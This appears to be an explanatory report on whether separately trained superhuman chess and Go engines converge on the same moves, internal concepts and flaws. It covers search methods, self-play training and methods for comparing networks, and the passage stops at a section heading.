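# Do independently trained superhuman game engines converge on the same concepts and flaws?

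## What are these engines, and how independent is their training?

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a board game. People call an engine superhuman if it can beat the best human players in normal play, as the best chess and Go engines have been able to do for years. The chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Since then, companies, academics and groups of volunteers have built many more superhuman engines.

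Superhuman game engines often choose the same moves. Researchers have found human concepts inside several of them, and a number of Go engines lose to the same odd strategy. This report is about convergence, meaning that separately trained engines are more similar than chance and playing strength alone would make them. Engines can converge in their moves, internal concepts or errors, and convergence in one does not guarantee convergence in the others. Some of it may come from the game itself, because the same moves win for every engine. But engines may also converge because their builders used the same training method, or because one project trained its engine on another's data. Separating these explanations requires some knowledge of how the engines work and what each project borrowed from the others.

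### Search and evaluation

Nearly every strong engine combines search and evaluation. The search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation function gives each position the search reaches a number for how good it is for one side. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Engines need evaluation because no computer can search chess or Go to the end of the game, and they need search because an estimate made without it can miss a capture two moves away.

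Engines differ in how they choose which move to examine next, how they score positions and how they combine those scores to rate a move. In Plaat's comparison, classical engines examine moves in order, score positions with handwritten rules and combine the scores by minimax, which assumes that each side always picks its best move. Newer self-play engines use earlier results to choose where to search next, score positions with a neural network and average the scores. Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, now uses classical search with a small neural network instead of handwritten scoring rules.

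### One move in Stockfish

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as minimax while skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose White has two candidate moves, A and B. The search works through Black's replies to A and finds that the best of them leaves White ahead by 0.3 pawns. It then turns to B, and the first reply it tries leaves White behind by 0.5 pawns. Black may have an even better reply, so B is worth at most −0.5 to White. That is worse than A, so the search can drop B without looking at Black's other replies. This saves a lot of work when the engine tries good moves early, so Stockfish searches to a shallow depth first and uses the results to order the moves for the next, deeper pass. It also searches moves that look unpromising less deeply, which risks missing a strong move that plain alpha-beta would find at full depth.

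Stockfish scores the position at the end of each line it searches with an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network that Yu Nasu first proposed for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, describes the January 2021 version. The network's input is two lists of 41,024 zeros and ones, one from each king's viewpoint. Each entry stands for a combination such as "my king is on this square and my knight is on that one". The first layer condenses each list into 256 numbers, and two small layers of 32 units each then turn these 512 numbers into a single score. The first layer has about 10.5 million parameters, compared with 17,500 in the rest of the network.

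That lopsided shape makes the network fast. When a knight moves, one entry in each list switches off and another switches on, so the engine can update the first layer by subtracting one column of 256 weights and adding another, instead of recomputing it. A capture changes three entries. Only a king move forces a fuller recalculation. By cp4space's figures, Stockfish examined about 50 million positions per second with this network, half its speed with handwritten rules. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine with a much bigger network, examined about 40,000. Stockfish's networks have grown since, but they still work on the same principle.

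The network's inputs omit some information about the position, such as whether a king may still castle. According to cp4space, this is acceptable because the network supplies only an approximation that takes little compute, at the ends of a very deep search.

### One move in AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero or KataGo

The other large family of engines uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with a network that has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, roughly predicting which move the search will choose. The value estimates who will win. The search adds positions to a tree one at a time, and each step is called a visit.

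A visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way, the engine takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far behind that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of visits the move has had, N is the number of visits to the position as a whole, and c is a constant that sets how much the engine explores. Take a position with 100 visits, and let c be 1. Move A has a policy of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its total is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.17. Move B has a policy of 0.3, 15 visits and an average of 0.05, which gives 0.05 + 0.3 × 10 / 16, or about 0.24. The next visit goes to B, even though A looks slightly better so far, because B has had little attention for its probability.

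When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The engine includes that value in the average for each move along the path, reversing the sign at every other step because the players alternate. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the engine usually plays the move with the most visits.

Minimax and MCTS both look ahead, but they can go wrong in different places. Pure minimax tries every move because, as Plaat puts it, deep attacks may hide behind harmless-looking ones, while MCTS deliberately leaves some moves out. If the policy gives the move that refutes a plan a probability near zero, MCTS may not examine that move for a very long time. And if the value estimates are wrong for a whole type of position, averaging more of them does not correct the error.

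### The self-play loop

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules and from games against itself. The loop is simple to describe. A network with random weights plays both sides of many games, using MCTS for every move and some added randomness so that the games differ. For each position the program stores how the search divided its visits among the moves and, once the game is over, who won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

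(z − v)² − Σ π log p

summed over the stored positions. In the first term z is the actual result and v the network's value, so the term pushes the value toward the result. In the second, π is the share of visits that the search gave to a move and p is the policy's probability for it, so the policy learns to imitate the search. A better policy and value make the next search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and the loop starts again.

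The network learns from search, which always plays somewhat better than the network alone. Training uses no human games, which is the main reason to take agreement between such an engine and human theory seriously. The lack of human games also limits the method, because the network learns only about positions that its own play reaches or nearly reaches.

Playing the games also takes by far the most compute, because each stored position requires hundreds or thousands of network evaluations. According to cp4space, generating the data takes orders of magnitude more compute than training on it. Projects therefore have a strong reason to use another project's games when they are freely available.

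### The rules of Go

The later sections use a few rules of Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones never move. A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a grid line. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

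An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Under most rules, a player may not fill the last liberty of their own stones unless the move captures something. The opponent can still capture a group with one eye by filling every outside liberty and then playing into the eye, because that last move makes the capture. A group with two separate eyes is permanently alive because the opponent would have to fill both at once. When two groups without two eyes surround each other, the fight becomes a race that the side with more liberties usually wins, and a player who miscounts by one liberty can lose dozens of stones.

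Ko is a shape in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player must first play elsewhere. This rule doesn't prevent longer cycles, which can occur, for instance, when three kos are open at once. Many rule sets therefore add superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Some rule sets without superko declare the game void if such a cycle occurs.

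At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins. White receives some points, called komi, to make up for Black moving first. A weaker player can take a handicap by starting with two or more black stones on the board.

### The engines

The table lists the engines that appear in the rest of the report.

| Engine | Game | Builders and first year | Method | Source of training positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
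| Stockfish | Chess | Volunteers, 2008 | Alpha-beta; NNUE since 2020 | Its own searches, later also Leela Chess Zero's games |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | DeepMind, 2017 | MCTS, convolutional network | Own self-play |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | Volunteers, 2018 | MCTS; convolutional, then transformer networks | Own self-play |
| Leela Zero | Go | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers, 2017 | MCTS, convolutional network | Own self-play and ELF OpenGo's games |
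| ELF OpenGo | Go | Facebook, 2018 | MCTS, convolutional network | Own self-play |
| MiniGo | Go | Open-source group with Google engineers, 2018 | MCTS, convolutional network | Own self-play |
| SAI | Go | Researchers in Italy, 2019 | Leela Zero's code, with a value for every komi | Own self-play |
| KataGo | Go | David Wu, later with volunteers, 2019 | MCTS, convolutional networks that also predict the score | One pool of self-play games |
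| FineArt | Go | Tencent, 2016 | Neural network and search | Largely unpublished |
| Golaxy | Go | A Chinese company, 2018 | Neural network and search | Largely unpublished |

A convolutional network processes the board through small overlapping windows, while a transformer, the design behind language models, lets every square exchange information directly with every other square. Leela Chess Zero's developers have used transformers since 2022. In *Lc0 Blog Post*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Matovic (2024) quotes their report that the transformer BT4 was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than T78, their best convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation. Both networks played from their policy alone, without search. A 300-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 85 per cent. Another forum member remarked that Leela stood only fifth in a well-known engine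 championship, and Matovic replied that a gain without search need not carry over to full games.

Stockfish is rated above 3,600 on engine rating lists, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the difference is only a rough measure of Stockfish's lead over people.

KataGo is the strongest Go engine whose code and networks anyone can download. Its training run is still improving the engine, and according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, users can contribute by donating time on their graphics cards. The project also offers separate networks for the 9-by-9 board and for boards larger than 19 by 19. The new version can report the probability that a game will end without a result because of a triple ko.

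### What "superhuman" means

"Superhuman" describes an engine's results against people in ordinary games and doesn't require perfect play. A match in Seoul in July 2026 gives some idea of the size of KataGo's lead over people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against it with a two-stone handicap. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

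Besides the handicap, Shin had favorable time conditions. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The newspaper valued the two stones at about 17 points. In the second game, Shin planned to protect that lead by reducing KataGo's room for a comeback early on, and he won narrowly, by 4.5 points. Playing AlphaGo without a handicap, Lee Sedol won one of five games in 2016, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three of his in 2017.

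观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put Shin's chance of winning at 99 per cent when the deciding game began, but it also cited South Korean press reports that KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones and that few people had expected Shin to win the match. These claims are consistent if the 99 per cent is an engine's estimate, as it presumably is. A value network trained by self-play predicts the result of a game between players like itself. KataGo would almost never lose to itself from such a position, but a human can lose 17 points over a couple of hundred moves, as Shin had just done in the first game.

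So the best human needed a handicap of about two stones against KataGo at 20 seconds a move. The match does not show that people have caught up in even games, or measure how far KataGo is from perfect play. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had already beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games in 2023 by exploiting a weakness, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong that Shin was the first. Choi reported Pelrine's result in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, a headline that reverses who won. Shin is a far stronger player than Pelrine but needed a handicap to win twice, because he tried to outplay the engine at Go, where it is superhuman. Pelrine instead steered it into a kind of position that it misjudges.

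### How independent are they?

Agreement between two engines is stronger evidence the less they share. Researchers can vary the random seed, the team, the architecture or the training data, and each change rules out a different explanation for the agreement.

Rerunning the same code with a new seed changes very little. The two runs start from different random weights and play different games, so if they end up with the same concept or flaw, luck is not the cause, but the method, the network design or the game could be. Successive networks from one run are even less independent, because each has learned from games that its predecessors played. People still compare such networks, partly because a full training run is too expensive to repeat.

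Having a new team with different programmers and settings helps to rule out a bug in one code base. It does much less to rule out a fault in the method, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo were all attempts to reproduce what DeepMind had published, using the same kind of search and network and the same training targets. Some engines also share code. SAI is a modified Leela Zero, and Leela Chess Zero began as an adaptation of Leela Zero to chess. After Facebook released ELF OpenGo's network, the Leela Zero project added games played by that network to its own training data, so a flaw found in both engines could have passed from ELF OpenGo to Leela Zero through those games.

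KataGo is somewhat less similar to the other engines. Wu kept the basic training loop but gave the network extra inputs, including the liberties of groups and the outcome of some simple capturing sequences, and trained it to predict the final score and the owner of each point as well as the winner. These changes make KataGo a useful comparison with the plainer engines, but they also mean that a person put some of its Go knowledge there by hand. A probe that finds liberties inside KataGo's network, for example, has found information that the program computes and supplies as input.

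Comparing networks with different architectures is a stronger test in principle, but in practice they often share training data. The main KataGo run has trained networks of several sizes and designs on one pool of self-play games, and version 1.16.5 adds experimental support for training transformers. The strongest network at the time plays most of the games, and the others learn from the same positions, visit counts and results. If all of them misjudge a certain shape, the architecture is probably not the cause, but the pool may be. It might contain few examples of the shape, or examples with misleading results. Leela Chess Zero has the same problem. Its developers trained transformers on games played by convolutional networks, so T78 and BT4 have very different architectures but closely related training data.

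The sharing of training data between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero matters most, because the two engines otherwise look so independent. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and a tiny network, Leela uses MCTS and a huge one, and different people develop them. Their training was also separate when Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020. According to cp4space, the developers had the older Stockfish score millions of positions with a deep search, then fitted the network to those scores. That changed in 2021, and the developers now state in Stockfish's README that its networks learned from data provided by the Leela Chess Zero project.

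The README gives no proportions. The developers' notes on individual networks describe mixtures, in which training often starts with positions that Stockfish scored itself and continues with large sets of positions from Leela's self-play games. Each Leela position comes with the score that Leela's search gave it and the result of the game. Stockfish takes neither Leela's weights nor its policy, since it has no use for a policy. Stockfish still uses its own search, but its evaluation of positions comes in large part from Leela, so some of the agreement between the two engines' evaluations today comes from training Stockfish on Leela's data.

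Older versions of chess engines provide more independent pairs. The Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in DeepMind's 2017 and 2018 experiments had no neural network, and AlphaZero's training included no Stockfish games. The two engines also had different search methods, evaluation methods, development teams and sources of knowledge. The first NNUE networks, from 2020, are nearly as suitable for comparison because they were trained on Stockfish's own scores, before Leela's data was used.

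In Go, every superhuman engine with a published design belongs to the same broad family, because minimax search never worked well and MCTS, introduced in 2006, did much better. ELF OpenGo and KataGo are probably the best available pair, since they trained on separate games and their networks differ in some of what they predict. FineArt and Golaxy might add more variety, but their makers have published too little to tell. KataGo's networks and games are free to download, so if Golaxy chooses the same move as KataGo, outsiders cannot know whether Golaxy's developers used them.

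## How can we tell whether two engines agree for the same reasons?

We need separate measures of agreement for moves, internal concepts and errors. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, distinguishes similar outputs from similar internal activations. Two networks with the same outputs may have computed them differently. Different outputs do imply different activations at some layer, unless the last layer alone explains the difference.

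Errors are outputs too, but they should be examined separately from correct moves. If two strong engines both play the right move, its being right is enough to explain the agreement, whereas agreement on the same wrong move needs another explanation.

### Moves and evaluations

The simplest measure is the match rate:

match rate = positions where both engines choose the same move / all positions tested

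Between 2010 and 2012, Don Dailey, who helped program the chess engine Komodo, built a well-known tool for comparing engines' move choices. According to the computer-chess site rebel13.nl, it gave each engine 8,238 positions, recorded its first choice in each and counted the matches for every pair of engines. People used it mainly to catch copying. According to the same site, it exposed several supposedly original engines as derivatives of two older ones, Rybka 3 and Fruit 2.1.

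If one move wins and all the others lose, any competent search finds the winning move, so strong engines agree however they were built. A chess player raised this as an objection in *Similarity Detector Available*, a forum thread about an early version of Dailey's tool, and suggested using complicated positions instead of random ones. Other positions have several equally good moves. A contributor to another thread, *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?*, pointed out that an engine picking at random among perfect moves might match Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero less than half the time.

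How often two engines choose the same move depends heavily on which positions are tested. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 positions have a single good move, which both engines find, and that the other 400 have four equally good moves, from which each engine picks at random. The engines will match on all 600 of the forced positions and about 100 of the others, a match rate of 70 per cent, even if they have nothing in common except their strength. If only 300 of the positions were forced, the same engines would match 47.5 per cent of the time. A match rate therefore means little unless it is compared with other match rates on the same positions, preferably those of other pairs of engines of similar strength.

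One way to check is to leave out forced positions, where only one move is good. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of chess positions that engines call equal, uses an "only-move margin", the gap between an engine's evaluations of its first and second choices. Dropping positions with a large margin leaves those with at least two moves the engine rates about equally. Another way is to compare more than the first choice. Levene and Bar-Ilan, in *Comparing move choices of chess search engines*, collected the top five moves of the engines Fritz 8 and Junior 9 after 15 and 30 minutes of analysis.

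Rebel13.nl concedes that Dailey's tool is somewhat less useful now because engines search so deeply, which arguably pushes them toward the same moves. To compare what two networks learned, researchers can switch off the search and compare the policies directly.

Even a sizeable match rate may not show that an engine plays more like one group of players than another. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a version of Leela rated about 2700 matched 40 per cent of human moves, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

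The usual way to compare evaluations is to correlate two engines' scores over a set of positions. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so there is no need to convert Stockfish's pawns into Leela's expected results. Easy positions inflate this measure too. If one side is a queen ahead in half the positions, the scores of any two engines that can count pieces will correlate well, so the test should use mostly roughly balanced positions.

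### Probing for a concept

A probe is a simple model that tries to recover a concept from a network's activations. The experimenter runs many positions through the network and records the activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers h for each position. A separate program computes the true value of the concept, for example whether only one side has both its bishops. The experimenter then fits weights w and a constant b so that

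w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true value, and tests the result on new positions. For a yes-or-no concept, a threshold turns the number into an answer, and guessing scores 50 per cent if the two answers are equally common. This probe is linear, meaning that it only takes a weighted sum, so it has little power to work out the concept for itself.

Some concepts can be read almost directly from a network's input. For example, a weighted sum can count queens from a plain list of pieces and squares, so finding the number of queens in the network's activations proves very little about what it has computed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares probes of the activations with probes of the input. If the activation probes do better, the network has computed something relevant to the concept.

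A probe can also score well because it has learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this in their work on language networks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appears. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. They then defined

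selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In one experiment, the real task was to identify parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on it and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it could do the meaningless control task nearly as well as the real one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that when selectivity is low, the experimenter cannot tell whether the probe relied on something other than the concept. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

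Whole chess positions seldom recur the way words do, so a control task for chess needs a basis other than repetition. One of the controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could be adapted. The paper's probes read a language model's activations at successive points in a chain of reasoning, and they could score well just by detecting how far along the chain each activation came from. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point in the chain. The chess equivalent might shuffle king-safety labels among positions with the same material. A probe that detected only material, which is correlated with king safety, would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

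Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. That score made it look like the least selective method compared, but other results in the paper suggested otherwise. The control task relies on the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. But if they preserve each word's identity very clearly, a probe can easily look up the word's label.

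In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether probe accuracy indicates how much a concept matters to an engine. They retrained Stockfish's network several times, each time leaving out all positions that showed one concept, and had each retrained version play 9,000 games against the normal one. The version trained without positions where only one side had both bishops was 21.7 Elo points weaker, while the version trained without the equivalent knight positions was 10.0 points weaker. Yet probes of the normal network recovered the two concepts almost equally well.

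Across six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy correlated with the Elo loss at 0.69. The drop in accuracy from the normal network to the retrained one correlated more strongly, at 0.83, or 0.92 when the probe was a neural network. Six concepts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the bishops and knights show that concepts with equal probe scores can differ in importance.

Pálsson and Björnsson also found that linear probes can miss information. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. Late in training, the reconstructed positions still contained the information about White's queen that the probes were trained to detect, but a linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers fell because a weighted sum could no longer extract that information. This counts against Hewitt and Liang's advice to prefer simple probes. A linear probe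 can miss a concept that a small, tightly packed network like Stockfish's represents, and a more powerful probe can learn a concept that the network lacks, so using both kinds, with controls, is safer than relying on either alone.

If well-controlled probes find king safety in two engines, both networks contain information about it, but they may use it differently or not at all. McGrath and colleagues say their own probes measure correlation, not causation. People also choose which concepts to probe for, so the method cannot discover a shared concept that nobody has named.

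### Comparing activations with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks without a list of concepts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it because the neurons of separately trained networks don't line up, so comparing them one by one makes no sense. CKA compares relations between positions instead. The experimenter shows both networks the same positions and subtracts each neuron's average activation. For each network, a table then records how similar the activations are for every pair of positions, using the dot product. If K is the first network's table and L the second's,

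CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of positions i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high if both networks treat the same positions as alike, even if one network has many more neurons than the other.

CKA can be high just because the inputs resemble each other. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added so much noise to the weights of two image networks that they were effectively random, then compared their first layers and got a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy trained further on similar images scored only 0.95. The random networks scored high because similar images produce similar activations in almost any network, especially in the early layers. Cui and colleagues then subtracted the part of each table that the similarity of the images could predict, which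 lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The same problem could arise with board positions, since two positions from one game may differ by only a few pieces.

Wide networks are another source of false similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of examples. Choosing the best-matching layers inflates the score further. Two networks with 20 layers each offer 400 pairs, and the highest of 400 scores will look impressive even if all of them are noise.

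Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling which example goes with which row of one network's activations. They recompute the score after each of many shuffles and count only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. If a study reports the highest-scoring pair of layers, they also take the highest-scoring pair in each shuffle. They applied this to earlier claims that image and language networks become more alike as they grow. Most of the apparent convergence in CKA and similar measures disappeared, though the networks still agreed on which examples are close neighbors.

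This correction alone would not be enough for game engines. Shuffling also destroys the similarity that comes from the positions themselves, so the correction would still count that similarity as agreement between the networks. A careful study also needs Cui's correction, or at least an untrained network for comparison.

A low CKA score is also hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two networks can rank all distances between examples in the same order and still fail a CKA test. CKA measures one kind of geometric similarity, and its score does not show which concepts the networks use.

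### Shared errors

Error consistency measures whether two engines go wrong on the same positions more often than chance would predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between raters, to right and wrong answers. If the engines are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independent engines would both be right or both be wrong with probability

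expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the engines err on exactly the same positions.

Take two engines with invented results. Each errs on 50 of 1,000 positions. If their errors were independent, they would overlap on 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 positions, but they overlap on 20:

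| | Engine B right | Engine B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engine A right | 920 | 30 |
| Engine A wrong | 30 | 20 |

The observed agreement is (920 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.94. The expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

The raw agreement of 94 per cent is not very informative. With these error rates, the engines would agree on 90 per cent of positions even if they never made the same mistake, and unrelated engines would agree on about 90.5 per cent. The number of shared errors is more informative. The engines share eight times as many as chance predicts, but this excess adds only 3.5 points to the raw agreement.

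*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more concrete meaning. If two engines are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.37 is what we would expect if one copied the other's right or wrong result on 37 per cent of positions and was independent on the rest. The number doesn't imply that any copying took place. The paper also recommends reporting a confidence interval, since kappa can depend on a handful of errors. For the invented engines, a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.49, even with 1,000 positions.

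Kappa is hard to use on ordinary positions because superhuman engines make few errors on them. It is undefined if neither engine errs, and zero if only one of them is perfect. Unequal accuracy also lowers the maximum possible kappa. If engine A errs on 50 positions and engine B on 10, kappa cannot exceed about 0.32, even if A errs on all 10 of the positions B gets wrong. Researchers can choose harder positions or match the engines' strength by limiting their search, but the result then applies to those conditions.

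Kappa also treats any two wrong moves as agreement. One engine might lose by grabbing a pawn and the other by retreating too early, and kappa would count this as a shared error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative for language models that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. An engine's policy gives these probabilities for moves, so the same approach should work for engines.

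All of this requires knowing which moves are wrong. For chess endgames with few pieces, tablebases give the exact result of every position they cover. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used them to check both engines' moves. Elsewhere, researchers usually check moves with a stronger engine or a longer search, which misses any error it shares with the engines being tested. This biases the test against finding the most widespread errors.

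Shared errors are better evidence of a shared method than shared successes are, but they don't prove one. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. For example, two sorting programs can use different algorithms and always produce the same list.

### The transfer matrix

A test on ordinary positions may miss a serious weakness if the positions that expose it almost never arise in normal play. Researchers can look for such weaknesses with an adversary, a player trained only to beat one fixed engine, called the victim. They can then play the adversary against other engines without training it further. Success against those engines is called zero-shot transfer.

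With several adversaries and several engines, the results form a transfer matrix:

Tᵢⱼ = win rate against engine j of the adversary trained to beat engine i

The diagonal entries show how well each adversary beats its own victim, and the others show how well its attack transfers to other engines. The matrix need not be symmetric, because an attack on KataGo might beat Leela Zero while an attack on Leela Zero fails against KataGo.

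If an adversary trained to beat one engine also often beats another, that is strong evidence that the engines share a weakness, provided the adversary is a poor player in general. Otherwise it may win because it is the better player. Playing it against ordinary opponents much weaker than the two engines tests this. If it loses to them and still beats both superhuman engines, playing strength cannot explain the wins. The two engines also have to use a comparable number of search visits per move, because an attack may work against an engine with little search and fail against the same engine with more.

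Low transfer is much weaker evidence of a difference between engines than high transfer is of a shared flaw. An adversary trains against one engine and may depend on that engine's exact replies. A second engine might have the same blind spot but avoid losing only because it plays a different move before the flaw is exposed. To find out, researchers can train the adversary further against the second engine, or have a person who understands the strategy adapt it. Even testing every adversary against every engine covers only the weaknesses that the adversaries found.

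### Three rival explanations

We can't tell from any of these measures whether two engines agree because the game forces them to, because of their training recipe, or because they share data. But these three explanations lead to different predictions.

If the game itself causes the agreement, engines with different methods and separate data should agree too, mostly in positions where one move is clearly better. Stronger engines should also agree more than weaker ones. This explanation works well for good moves and for basic concepts such as material. It fits errors less naturally, since engines win more by avoiding them, but some positions may be hard for any engine with a limited search, for instance because the refutation of a tempting move lies very deep. A high kappa might then reflect only the difficulty of the positions.

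If a shared recipe causes the agreement, engines that use the same method should agree more with one another than with equally strong engines of another kind, even if each generated its own games. Contributors to the forum thread on Leela's quiet moves suspected something like this, and one suggested that separate training runs may settle on the same move rather than the best one. Agreement on a move that is no better than the alternatives, or is worse, distinguishes this explanation from the first.

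Engines can agree because they share training data. Pálsson and Björnsson trained their Stockfish networks on a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated, so finding the same concept in those networks and in Leela would not show that two projects had discovered it independently. Borrowed code raises a similar problem, as the derivatives of Rybka showed. Stockfish and Leela allow a fairly direct test of whether shared data is the cause. If it is, their evaluations should have become more similar after Stockfish began training on Leela's games in 2021, by more than the improvement in both engines would explain.

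## Do human concepts appear inside neural game engines?

Many human concepts do appear, at least in the sense that they can be decoded from a network's activations with a probe. The clearest evidence comes from AlphaZero, which was trained without human games and so cannot have copied the concepts from them.

### AlphaZero's chess network

McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed AlphaZero for 209 concepts. They took 93 of them from Stockfish 8, which had no neural network and scored positions by combining hand-written formulas for material, pawn structure, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features. Many of the 93 are the same formula calculated for one side or one phase of the game. The researchers programmed the other 116 themselves. These are mostly more specific, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or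 whether the opponent threatens mate in one.

AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer, at many points in a million-step training run. A penalty on the weights made each probe rely on a small share of the activations. The researchers drew positions from 100,000 human games, trained most probes on 100,000 positions, and scored the probes for numerical concepts on another 30,000. For these concepts the score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. The researchers rescaled the scores for yes-or-no concepts so that guessing also scores 0.

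Many concepts scored low on both the raw input and the untrained network, so their scores rose later because of training. For many of them, the rise came at around 32,000 steps. Stockfish's total score could barely be predicted from the network before 16,000 steps. The prediction passed an r² of 0.75 at layer 10 by 64,000 steps and stopped improving at about 128,000. McGrath and colleagues report that scores in the trained network typically climbed through the first ten layers and then levelled off.

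Some concepts followed other patterns. The score for mate threats rose throughout the network. This concept depends on what the opponent could do with the next move, so the network contains some information about the future even without search. Scores for threats, material and imbalance (Stockfish's term for the effect of particular combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight) peaked in an early layer and then fell. The network may use these concepts as intermediate results and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

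The concepts that the probes read worst mostly concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop. Scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probes' weights is the cause, because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece, and a probe that may use only a few activations has trouble adding them up. The same penalty probably explains why even the difference in material between the two sides, a simple sum over the input, became readable only after training. A low score may therefore reflect the probe's limits more than a lack of the concept in AlphaZero.

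To see which concepts predict the network's value output, the researchers also fitted a formula that estimated it from six Stockfish concepts, and repeated this throughout training. The weights for material and space were detectable by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000. When the formula used only piece counts, the relative piece values approached those in chess textbooks by 128,000 steps.

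Kramnik reached a similar order before seeing any of these results, by watching games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. In his view, the version from 64,000 steps was better mainly at judging king safety.

A second training run from a different random start developed much the same concepts, at similar points in training and in similar layers. But separate runs ended up favouring different replies in a well-known opening, so two networks can converge on readable concepts and still prefer different moves.

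These concepts cover only part of what the network computes. Most of the scores level off halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues infer that their list mainly describes the earlier layers. They also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels. They easily recognised some patterns, such as the squares that diagonal-moving pieces can reach or the number of enemy pieces that can move to each square, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

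### What the Stockfish labels add

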